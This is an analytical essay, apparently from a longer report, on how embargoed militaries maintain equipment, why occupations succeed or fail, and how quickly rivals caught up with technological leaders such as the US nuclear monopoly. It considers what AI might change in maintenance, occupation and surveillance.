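Much of Iran's fleet stopped working within months. The CIA's *Iran* (1980), written that May, found mechanics already stripping some F-14s to repair others. It predicted that few if any F-14s would be airworthy after the end of the year. But Iran had about a dozen of them on border patrol within days of the start of fighting with Iraq in September. It still had large stocks of American parts, and it released pilots from prison to fly.

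Estimates of how many of Iran's F-14s kept working during the eight-year war with Iraq differ widely. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) lists 30 of 76 as operational in September 1980 and at most 15 of 70 in July 1984. Air & Space Magazine, relying on Iranian pilots' accounts, gives 40 for 1984 and 25 for 1986. Iran flew 25 over Tehran in February 1985, so the CIA's 1984 figure was probably too low as a count of aircraft that could fly, though some of those 25 may have lacked working radars or missiles.

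The sources also disagree about the cause of the decline. Air & Space Magazine blames a lack of qualified mechanics more than a lack of parts. The CIA describes both problems. About 120 foreign technicians, many of them Filipino or Korean, did or supervised the difficult work on Iran's aircraft, and the aircraft stripped for parts had almost nothing left to take. The two causes are hard to separate because an inexperienced mechanic may replace a part that a better mechanic would have repaired.

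Smugglers bought or stole American parts for Iran, including some from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Engineers copied certain components and adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, so that the F-14 could carry it. Iran had less success with harder jobs. In 1984 its aircraft industry was trying to make engine parts for the F-4, an older American fighter, and mostly failing. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, says the drive for self-sufficiency also helped Iran's missile and drone programmes. Iran never built a replacement for the F-14, but it learned to make simpler weapons in large numbers.

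After the war the fleet shrank much more slowly. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) reports about 24 F-14s in service in 2019, nearly the same as the estimate for 1986. The two counts come from different sources, and Iran flew its aircraft less in peacetime. Still, the steep fall and long plateau fit what N = p/u would predict for a fleet with a small, steady supply of parts. After retiring its own F-14s in 2006, the United States shredded them to keep their parts from reaching Iran. Iran had perhaps ten working F-14s when the 2026 war began. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* describes satellite images from that March showing at least eight wrecks at Isfahan after Israeli airstrikes, though one aviation historian thinks some were wooden decoys.

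The embargo therefore did not ground Iran's F-14s in 47 years, and enemy bombs may have ended their service before a lack of parts did. But it limited what Iran could do with them. Iranians claim that F-14s shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, of which The Space Review lists 55 as confirmed, but Iran used them mainly to guard cities and its oil terminal at Khark Island. Ronald Bergquist, a retired American colonel quoted in Air & Space Magazine, explains that Iran and Iraq both held their fighters back because neither could count on replacing losses. A small fleet that is hard to replace can discourage attacks but is poorly suited to conquest.

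### The Afghan Air Force

The United States built an air force for the Afghan government and paid contractors to maintain most of it. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, reports that Afghans did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they already knew. They did 40 percent on two types of light aircraft and none on the Black Hawk, the more complex American helicopter that was due to replace the Mi-17. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that switching to the Black Hawk pushed the expected date of self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. The American military made the switch partly to protest Russia's annexation of Crimea and partly because Russian parts had become hard to get.

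In January 2021 American advisers estimated that, without contractors, none of the Afghan Air Force's aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. Most of the contractors then left. SIGAR (2021) counted 409 in April and 101 in June, excluding those who worked on Mi-17s. The share of Black Hawks ready for use fell from 77 percent in May to 39 percent in June.

SIGAR also recorded how many qualified Afghan mechanics each type of aircraft had, as a percentage of the number it needed. The figures for five of the seven types in June 2021 were:

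| Aircraft | Basic level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi-17 helicopter | 781% | 372% | 579% |
| AC-208 light attack plane | 233% | 120% | 125% |
| A-29 light attack plane | 58% | 45% | 88% |
| C-130 transport plane | 28% | 0% | 33% |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The Black Hawks had almost enough junior mechanics but no certified senior ones, which is consistent with the sudden drop in readiness. But the AC-208 had more than enough mechanics at every level, and its readiness still fell from 93 percent to 63 percent in the same month. The Taliban were on the offensive and American air support had largely ended, so Afghan crews flew every type of aircraft at least 25 percent past its recommended maintenance intervals, and this overuse must explain part of the decline.

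Some of the remaining supplies also became useless. American contractors ran the computer system that listed Afghan stocks, and former Afghan officials told SIGAR that they had almost no access to it after the contractors left, so a warehouse might contain the right part without anyone knowing.

The government fell on 15 August, before its aircraft had worn out. The News International, quoting SIGAR's final report, reports that 131 of the 162 aircraft supplied by the United States were usable on 31 July, though SIGAR counts aircraft in short-term maintenance as usable. SIGAR blames the collapse on many things besides maintenance, including the loss of American airstrikes, unpaid wages and commanders who negotiated their own surrender. Failing aircraft made these problems worse, because isolated bases relied on them for ammunition and evacuating the wounded.

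The Taliban then faced the same problem with even less help. Afghan pilots had flown 46 aircraft out of the country, and American troops had disabled 73 more in Kabul. In Defense Mirror's *Afghanistan Repairs 70 Aircraft, Helicopters Intentionally Damaged by U.S. Forces*, a Taliban official says that technicians took parts for the repairs from wrecks because they could not buy any. The claim may be exaggerated, but Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters* shows a restored Mi-17 in October 2025 and reports that the Taliban had partially restored some Black Hawks that June. Afghan technicians could evidently do more than the American forecasts implied, but they still had no factory for engines or rotor blades, and the supply of wrecks was limited.

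American help had slowed Afghan mechanics' learning. Contractors were supposed to teach them, but the army needed aircraft every day, so the contractors often did the repairs themselves. When the contractors went back to teaching in 2021, Afghans attended more classes and took charge of more equipment. SIGAR reports that this delayed the predicted fall in aircraft availability.

### China after the Soviet withdrawal

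China lost its foreign experts while it was still building its industry. By 1959 about 11,000 Soviet specialists had worked there, on projects that included steel mills, refineries and aircraft factories. *Between Aid and Restriction*, by the historians Shen and Xia, describes the Soviet nuclear aid between 1954 and 1957, all of which was officially for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union built a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), helped find and mine uranium, and trained Chinese scientists and technicians.

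In June 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb. A year later he recalled the Soviet specialists working in China. In a letter dated 18 July, Khrushchev (1960) complained that the Chinese were trying to turn them against the Soviet Communist Party. By China's count, 1,390 experts left and the Soviet Union cancelled 343 contracts and 257 joint projects. Work stopped on many half-built plants. It is hard to say how much damage the withdrawal did, because Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialisation, was already causing famine and economic collapse.

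China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the Soviet experts withdrew, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. It still had the finished factories and the training, and Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid laid the foundation for the programme. China's use of uranium in its first bomb supports their conclusion. The Soviet Union had already delivered most of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, while work on a reactor to make plutonium had barely begun. The reactor did not start until 1966.

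Aircraft engines took China far longer. It was copying Soviet jets in the 1950s, but some of its best fighters still used Russian engines in the 2010s. A country can justify almost any cost and any amount of handwork to build a few prototype bombs, but an air force needs hundreds of engines that each last thousands of hours, which requires materials and methods that give consistent results.

### What sets the rate of decay

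Stocks of parts give the owner time, but a ten-year supply lasts ten years only at the expected rate of use. Iran went through its stock quickly once it was at war. One missing item can also make the rest useless. By 1986 Iran had run out of the thermal batteries that power Phoenix missiles in flight, so it could not fire the ones it had left.

The Mi-17 and Black Hawk fit the expectation that complex machines decay faster, but Iran's fighters fit it less well. The CIA estimated that 40 percent of the F-14s were operational in 1980, compared with 60 percent of the F-5s, a much simpler American jet, and that both had fallen to between 20 and 25 percent by 1984. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a simple design does little to keep a jet operational if its owner flies it hard and cannot buy parts.

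Mechanics also rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has written down. A manual can list the steps of a repair, but an experienced mechanic recognises the sound of a worn bearing and knows which warnings matter. The Afghan unit that flew special forces had expert Mi-17 mechanics, but its commanders expected them to need about six years to switch to the Black Hawk. That estimate included formal training and English lessons, so only part of the time was for gaining tacit knowledge.

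Even the maker can lose tacit knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish an old type of nuclear warhead in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Most of the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left, and few records survived. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product was faulty. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the earlier workers never knew and so could not have written down.

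An owner cut off from a machine's maker can still get many parts from other suppliers. Iran could buy tyres and seats from many sellers, and it got parts for its Boeing 707s and 747s by changing the planes' registrations from military to civilian. F-14 parts were almost impossible to find because only the United States made them. An owner is therefore most vulnerable when it depends on a part that has only one maker and no civilian use.

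### What AI could replace

AI looks most useful where the people cut off from outside support lack expertise. The Afghans had nearly enough basic Black Hawk mechanics but no senior ones, and many recruits had to learn English before they could train. An AI system could have explained each repair in Dari or Pashto, interpreted photographs of the damage and helped the mechanics decide which aircraft to strip for parts. It could also have listed the contents of every warehouse if someone had photographed the shelves.

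The availability formula shows how much such advice helps. Suppose a 60-day repair consists of five days of diagnosis, 53 days of waiting for a part and two days of work. If AI cuts the diagnosis to one day, downtime falls to 56 days and availability rises only from 25 to 26 percent. If AI instead designs a substitute that a local workshop can make in seven days, downtime falls to 14 days and availability rises to 59 percent. Redesign could therefore raise availability far more than faster diagnosis, but only for an owner with a workshop that can make the part.

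Tacit knowledge is a less certain obstacle. No AI could have learned about the Fogbank impurity from documents, since none mentioned it. An AI might have found the answer sooner by suggesting better experiments, but it would have needed a laboratory and people or robots to run them. An AI could also record what skilled workers do before they leave.

Special alloys are harder to replace. The blades in a modern jet engine work in gas hotter than their melting point, and they survive because of internal cooling and nickel-based alloys that contain other scarce metals. Germany's wartime engines wore out quickly for lack of such metals. An AI might find an alloy that needs less of them, or design an engine that runs cooler and gives less thrust, but it would still need ore, furnaces and long tests. It would also need an industrial base to replace the chips it runs on when they fail.

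China's first atomic bomb gives a rough idea of how much time better thinking can save. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested the bomb nine months later. If an AI had given China a perfect bomb design on the day the Soviet experts left, China would still have had to wait three and a half years for the uranium. To bring the test forward by more than a few months, the AI would have had to get the plant working sooner.

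## From victory to lasting control

An army wins a battle by killing or scattering its opponents, but a government needs most people to stay where they are, keep working and hand over part of what they produce. It has to know who they are and what they own, settle their disputes, pay its own staff and find the few trying to overthrow it. In the conquests that lasted, local lords, tax collectors and soldiers did most of this work.

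Controlling a country can also take more people than conquering it. A rule of thumb associated with the RAND analyst James Quinlivan is that keeping order in an unsettled country takes about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq in 2003, with about 25 million people, that meant 500,000 soldiers and police. The American-led coalition had taken Baghdad in three weeks with well under half that number.

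Meeting the recommended ratio of soldiers to population does not guarantee success. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*, a study for military planners, applied such ratios to the French war in Algeria and the British one in Kenya and found gaps in them. It concluded that political decisions were the common factor in its cases. France had more than 400,000 soldiers among about 10 million people in Algeria, twice the recommended ratio, and still conceded independence in 1962.

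### Why governments stopped beating guerrillas

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) provides the broadest evidence on armies and hostile populations. It covers 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, and in each the rebels fought as guerrillas, avoiding open battle and seeking support among the population. A government counted as winning if it destroyed the rebels' organisation or ended the war without political concessions.

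| Share of wars the government won | Before the First World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

Lyall and Wilson attribute the fall to a change in how armies get supplies. Nineteenth-century armies bought, requisitioned or stole most of their food and fodder from the people around them. Soldiers who did this every day learned who the local leaders were, who hated whom and who might change sides. An army built around tanks, trucks and aircraft needs fuel and spare parts that no village can provide. It operates from large bases supplied from far away, and many of its soldiers are busy running and repairing vehicles. Its soldiers see local people mostly from the road.

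An army suffering from "information starvation" cannot tell guerrillas from other villagers, so it punishes both. Villagers who expect punishment either way have less reason to refuse the rebels. A railway helped Kitchener win an open battle in Sudan, but between 1871 and 1917, armies that used railways did somewhat worse against guerrillas than armies that did not.

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by dividing the number of soldiers in each state's forces by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war. For wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies lowered the estimated chance of victory by 50 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent. The pattern also held within single decades, so it does not simply reflect change over time. Foreign occupiers did worse than home governments after 1917, and outside aid and a refuge across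 the border helped rebels in every period. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, because some of the margins of error run past 100 percent and a probability cannot fall by more than that.

They found that before 1918, a government with a larger share of the world's military and economic power was more likely to defeat guerrillas. In most of their models for later wars, that share made no clear difference.

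### Two divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson then compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of Iraq in 2003–04.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks a day | 5 | Highest of any US Army division |
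| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st Airborne Division had few armoured vehicles, so its soldiers patrolled on foot, often with Iraqi forces who knew the language. Tips from residents, which the division used to decide whom to arrest, rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week in January 2004. The 4th Infantry Division drove through towns to show its strength and detained people in large groups. A Defense Department official estimated that 80 percent of the prisoners taken by its artillery brigade had just been in the wrong place. The town of Sharqat lay on both sides of the boundary between the two divisions' areas, and its mayor asked the Americans to put all of it under the 101st.

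Troop numbers do not explain the difference, since the 101st had about three soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants while the task force that included the 4th had about ten. Local politics might explain some of it, because the 4th held Saddam Hussein's home region and the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had welcomed the invasion. The evidence is also skewed toward the 101st, because Wilson had been its chief of plans and many of the documents come from that division. Only 25 soldiers and marines answered the survey.

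The 101st's success did not last after it left. Lyall and Wilson report that residents gave fewer tips as its departure approached, because they did not yet trust the division that would replace it. A much smaller force took over in early 2004. That November, insurgents overran police stations in Mosul, the area's largest city, and most of the police deserted.

### What survives the criticism

Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto replied to Lyall and Wilson in 2010 that politics had changed along with armies. During the twentieth century, governments and publics came to accept that peoples had a right to rule themselves. This gave rebels more legitimacy abroad, made local elites less willing to work for an outside power and limited the violence that power could use. Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate against rebels even if armies had not mechanized.

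Fausto Scarinzi (2021), in *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome*, tested the supply argument on Cyprus, where Britain fought from 1955 to 1959 against EOKA, a Greek Cypriot group that wanted union with Greece. Lyall and Wilson put Britain in the second most mechanised group because they count its whole army, but the garrison in Cyprus had at most 60 light scout cars and sometimes replaced them with mules. By the end of 1956, almost 31,000 soldiers and nearly 5,000 police faced about 300 trained fighters and 750 village helpers. Cyprus had a little over half a million people, so there were more than three times as many soldiers and police per inhabitant as Quinlivan's rule requires.

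Greek Cypriots still told the British little. EOKA used informers in the police to choose which Greek officers to murder. As Greek officers resigned or stopped investigating, the government recruited from the Turkish minority, whose members made up 60 percent of the police by 1956. Few of the new men spoke Greek, and their presence made the police look like a tool of the Turkish community. The war ended in a political settlement under which Cyprus became independent in 1960 without joining Greece, and Britain kept two bases.

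Armoured units have also done well against guerrillas. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie summarises work with Jacob Walden on American and British units in Iraq from 2004 to 2008, which found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. A crew behind armour has more time to decide whether to shoot. In Ramadi in 2006, an American armoured brigade used its tanks to clear insurgents from the city, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months, but Sunni tribes in the province were turning against al-Qaeda at the same time, so the brigade's tactics don't fully explain the decline.

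Mechanisation is therefore at most a partial cause of the decline. The claim that forces need local information holds up better against the criticism. Van Wie agrees that tips from civilians become decisive once armour has cleared an area, and the British in Cyprus suffered from a lack of them. Soldiers on foot can collect information only if people are willing to give it and expect to be safe afterwards.

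### Extracting wealth from industrial societies

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to conquerors. He argues that a ruthless invader can repress opposition and force a modern society to work for it. His cases are German rule in Belgium and northern France in the First World War and in most of Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. *Vassals can be good for you*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, stresses that conquest "pays" here only in the limited sense that the invader can exploit the captured economy for its own purposes.

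Industrial development in the occupied country helps the occupier. A developed economy produces more beyond what its people need to survive, so there is more to take. Its factories, banks, railways and police answer to central offices, and an occupier can control much of the country through those offices. Its people depend on wages, coal and rations that the same offices distribute, so they risk losing these if they refuse to cooperate. To benefit, the occupier must also be willing to use force and put economic gain ahead of other aims.

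German-occupied France met these conditions. Germany charged it 20 million marks a day for the occupation, far more than the actual cost. Later estimates put France's payments at more than a third of its national output in 1941 and 1942, and about half in 1943. About 3,000 German police relied on roughly 100,000 French ones, though the German army was also close by. The occupied Soviet territories were much larger but yielded only a fraction as much. The Soviets had moved or destroyed much of the industry, and German rule there was so murderous that many people had little to gain from cooperating.

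Industrial workers in the Ruhr could stop production, but they could not live without it for long. In 1923, miners and railwaymen refused to serve the occupiers, and the German government paid their wages by printing money. The resistance lasted about eight months, until the currency had collapsed, and coal deliveries then resumed.

Liberman's findings conflict with Lyall and Wilson's less than they appear to, because the two works cover different situations. Lyall and Wilson's list of insurgencies includes an occupation only if it provoked a guerrilla war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a quiet and profitable one such as Germany's in Denmark would not appear. Liberman chose industrial societies, where an occupier has more to seize and people have more to lose.

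His cases provide less evidence about whether control lasts. Germany held Western Europe for about four years before outside armies drove it out. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for more than four decades. Its army was still one of the strongest in the world in 1989, when communist rule there collapsed within months once Moscow made clear that it would not use force to save it.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

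Iraq in 2003 had much of what the occupiers Liberman studied had used: ministries, a state payroll, oil revenue and a food ration that reached nearly every household. By May, looters had stripped most of the ministries. That month the American-led occupation authority dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs. This put several hundred thousand armed men out of work, along with many of the people who knew how to run the state.

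From 2007, the United States regained some of the cooperation it had lost by paying about 100,000 mostly Sunni men, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighbourhoods. More American troops arrived at the same time, and a large Shia militia declared a ceasefire. Violence fell sharply, but Small Wars Journal describes the result as a temporary settlement that deteriorated after the Americans withdrew. The Iraqi government found permanent jobs for only some of the guards and arrested others. In June 2014, the Islamic State took Mosul from a far larger Iraqi force.

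The United States removed Saddam Hussein, and Iraq still holds competitive elections. But Iraq did not become the stable, friendly democracy the United States had intended, and militias close to Iran became some of the most powerful groups in the country.

The first victory in Afghanistan resembled Cortés's. In late 2001 a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, with heavy air support, helped Afghan militias overthrow the Taliban in about two months. Governing the country afterwards was less successful. Foreign donors paid for about three quarters of public spending, so the government depended more on Washington than on its own taxpayers. The Taliban taxed trucks and harvests and ran courts that many villagers found quicker and less corrupt than the official ones. They had no air force and far worse equipment, but by 2021 they were running a working administration in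 much of the countryside. When American support ended, the government fell within months, and failing aircraft were only one of the reasons.

### What AI could take over

Some of the help occupiers once needed from local people is already easy to automate. A phone can translate a conversation, so a patrol no longer has to rely on an interpreter who may be lying or afraid. Language models can read petitions, land records and tax files in any major language, which would have let the Americans in Iraq run ministries with fewer experienced clerks. An AI system could also preserve knowledge of tribal ties and old quarrels when one division replaces another.

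Identifying people is harder, and depends on what the authorities already know. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras. The system produced about 2,000 alerts, only ten of them false, and led to 962 arrests. But it compared faces with photographs of people the police already wanted, so it would not have flagged a guerrilla with no record.

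Finding unknown guerrillas means predicting from behaviour, and even a small error rate can then flag more innocent people than guerrillas. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 guerrillas, and an AI system correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags one percent of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 guerrillas and 9,990 innocent people, so about 11 of every 12 people on it would be innocent. An army that arrested them all would repeat the 4th Infantry Division's mistake on a larger scale. For even half the people on the list to be guerrillas, the system would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 innocent people. Phone records and years of location data might make that possible, but only where nearly everyone carries a phone and the rebels are careless with theirs.

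Israel's experience in Gaza shows that control can fail even with a great deal of data. Before October 2023, Israel monitored the territory's phone network and guarded the border with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. But Israeli intelligence misjudged Hamas's plans, and Hamas attackers disabled many of these devices with cheap drones and crossed in large numbers. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on the company's servers. The ministry could look for another supplier, but the episode shows that an occupier may need the consent of a foreign company rather than that of local leaders.

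So far, governments have mostly used these tools alongside more people. When China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang, it advertised about 100,000 security jobs there in a single year and sent officials to stay in people's homes. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using a phone app for facial recognition in 2025, and by January 2026 it had roughly doubled its officers, to about 22,000. Iran's *Nazer* app, which the authorities use to enforce the dress code for women, relies partly on reports from approved volunteers. These cases show that better identification creates work for whoever has to make the arrests, but they don't prove that machines could never replace officers, because these governments wanted more enforcement and could afford both the tools and the people.

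### Robots, upkeep and consent

Robots that could make arrests would strengthen a ruler's control more than cameras do. Unlike the East India Company's sepoys, they would have no complaints about pay or religion, and they would not sympathise with a crowd or defect to a relative's militia. If robots also did the farming, mining and manufacturing, a general strike would not harm the ruler, and the population would lose the power that the Ruhr miners had for eight months.

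Today's robots are far from this. Ukrainian soldiers reported that one of their ground robots, armed with a machine gun, held a position for about 45 days in 2025. People controlled it remotely and had to reload and service it about every two days. Holding a trench is also easier than policing a town, where a robot would have to search flats, judge quarrels and tell a frightened person from a dangerous one.

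Hostile residents could easily reach machines spread among them and cut cables, block charging stations, paint over lenses or ambush repair crews. The occupier could bring technicians from home and keep them on guarded bases, but it would then have recreated the isolated army that Lyall and Wilson describe. If it hired local technicians instead, it would need far fewer collaborators than a colonial government did, but each one could do more damage. In Cyprus, EOKA needed only a few informers in the police to cripple the force.

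How much control a victor needs depends on what it wants. Taking half of a country's output, as Germany did in France, requires millions of people to keep working. Preventing a rival from building certain weapons requires much less cooperation. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors, sanctions and air patrols kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, although he still governed most of Iraq. He obstructed the inspectors for years and stopped cooperating with them in 1998, yet the Americans who searched the country after 2003 found no active programme. A leader in AI that wanted only to stop its rivals from catching up might settle for inspecting their data centres and chip factories rather than governing their countries.

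## How quickly rivals catch up

A leader that cannot stop its rivals from copying its technology keeps its lead only until they have copied it. From 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years. During those years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. A weak industrial base cannot explain why the United States did not prevent this, because it produced about half of the world's industrial output at the time.

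### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The official counts are lower than the older estimates in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, partly because NRDC, an environmental group, counts at the end of each year, while several official figures are for midyear.

| Year | Official count | NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
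| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The rest of American industry could do little to help build more bombs, because the plutonium came from three reactors in Washington State. The reactors were deteriorating, and their operators shut one down in 1946 to preserve it. Explosive castings ran short, and many of the wartime scientists had gone back to their universities. In the spring of 1948, tests proved new designs that needed less plutonium per bomb, and the stockpile then grew quickly.

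Hardly anyone knew how small the U.S. nuclear stockpile was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

Bombers and assembly crews were also scarce. In mid-1948 the Air Force had about 30 aircraft that could carry the weapon, all at one base in New Mexico. By January 1949 it had more than 120, and six teams to assemble the bombs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Each bomb weighed about five tons and was normally stored in pieces. Assembling one took almost a day according to Weapons and Warfare, or more than two days for the early models according to other accounts. At one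 bomb per team per day, six teams would have needed about three weeks to prepare the 133 bombs in that year's war plan.

Planners had wanted a much larger force from the start. A September 1945 Army Air Forces study, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces, estimated that crippling an enemy's ability to fight at the outset of a war would take a minimum of 123 bombs and an optimum of 466. The January 1949 plan, code-named Trojan, called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. That same month General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account not one crew completed the mission as briefed.

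Senior officers also doubted that the plan would win a war even if it worked. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that an attack on all 70 cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. The United States had few soldiers to stop them, having cut its army from about eight million in 1945 to under a million.

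### Why nobody used the monopoly

Some people argued for threatening the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, because doing so would be more dangerous later. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the Americans to demand a Soviet withdrawal from eastern Germany and to threaten Soviet cities if Moscow refused.

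President Truman rejected preventive war. He kept the bombs in civilian custody, and when the Soviets blockaded Berlin, he supplied the city by air. He sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not among the few that could carry atomic bombs. In April 1950 a policy paper, NSC-68, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not force a surrender.

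A shortage of bombs best explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first three years. It explains the summer of 1949 less well, because the stock was by then larger than both the 1945 minimum and the number in the Trojan plan, and the Harmon committee's doubts mattered more. Moral restraint is harder to weigh, because Truman never had an easy and certain way to disarm the Soviet Union and so never had to reject one. The United States still did not attack in 1959, when it had about 15,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's roughly 1,000. But the Soviet Union could by then have destroyed cities in reply, so this later caution is weak evidence of what Truman would have done with 1,000 bombs in 1947.

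The American nuclear monopoly ended earlier than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, just before Truman announced the test, the CIA repeated its estimate in a memorandum.

The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by June 1945, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. But espionage could not supply the materials. The Soviets had to find uranium in Central Asia and the parts of Europe they occupied, and they could not make plutonium in quantity until their first production reactor started in June 1948. Without spies, the American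 monopoly might have lasted until 1951, when the American stockpile was more than twice as large as in 1949.

The Soviet Union was unusually well placed to catch up because it had capable physicists, a government willing to spend almost anything, and enough land and soldiers to make attacking its laboratories very risky. A smaller state might not have caught up in four years, or the United States might have stopped it. In a race to build AGI, the states that are behind could also have reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if these states believe AGI brings domination, they have an incentive to attack before the leader finishes building it.

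### Cost and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains which states adopt new ways of fighting by the money and organisational change required. The financial burden depends on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational burden depends on how far an armed force must change its training, careers and sense of purpose to use the innovation. If an innovation is expensive but easy to absorb, rich states copy it soon and keep their rank. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers may gain on established powers because they have less to reorganise. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few states adopt it and the leader stays ahead for a long time.

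His cases fit this pattern fairly well. Aircraft carriers were expensive and forced navies to promote pilots over gunnery officers. Britain built the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but only a handful of countries have operated large carriers. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, and younger groups took it up, but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not. The atomic bomb was very expensive but needed little reorganisation at first, since air forces already had bomber crews. The next country to build one was the Soviet Union, a large industrial state.

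The organisational variable is the weaker part of the theory, because it is easier to judge how disruptive an innovation was after seeing who failed to adopt it. The theory gives a mixed forecast for AI. Training a leading model costs more than most states can afford, but running someone else's published model costs far less. An army that gets the model cheaply must still decide which staff officers to replace and how far to trust the software, and the first country to build the model has no obvious advantage in making those decisions.

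### Complexity

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become harder. They compare Imperial Germany with China. Germany put its first dreadnought battleships into service in 1909, three years after Britain, and by the First World War its ships were about as good as Britain's. China began work on a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22 in the 1990s and stole large amounts of data on American aircraft, but it still had to use Russian engines when the fighter, the J-20, entered service.

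They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others in ways that designers discover only by testing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge that stolen drawings do not contain. Soviet engineers copied the atomic bomb, and by 1947 they had taken apart and reproduced the B-29. These copies fit the argument because both originals were simpler than a modern fighter.

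China has gained ground since 2019. It now fits its own engines to the J-20, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. A rival can also offset a weapon's advantage without copying the weapon. China built missiles that threaten American carriers long before it had comparable carriers of its own. Comparing Germany and China a century apart cannot show how much the complexity of weapons affected the speed of catching up, because the two cases differed in many other ways.

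Gilli and Gilli's argument applies well to the machines that make advanced chips. It applies less well to the AI models that run on those chips, because a finished model is a file, and anyone who copies it has the whole working product. To build the next model, though, a thief would still need the know-how of the team that trained the stolen one.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains economic leadership from a technological revolution is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy. This differs from a common view that leadership goes to the country that invents the key products and dominates the new industries. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and depends more on large numbers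 of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

Around 1900, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became more productive. Ding credits American colleges that trained mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the late 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's chips, and many Americans expected Japan to take the lead. It did not. Ding credits the much larger supply of software engineers in the United States, which let American firms of all kinds put computers to use.

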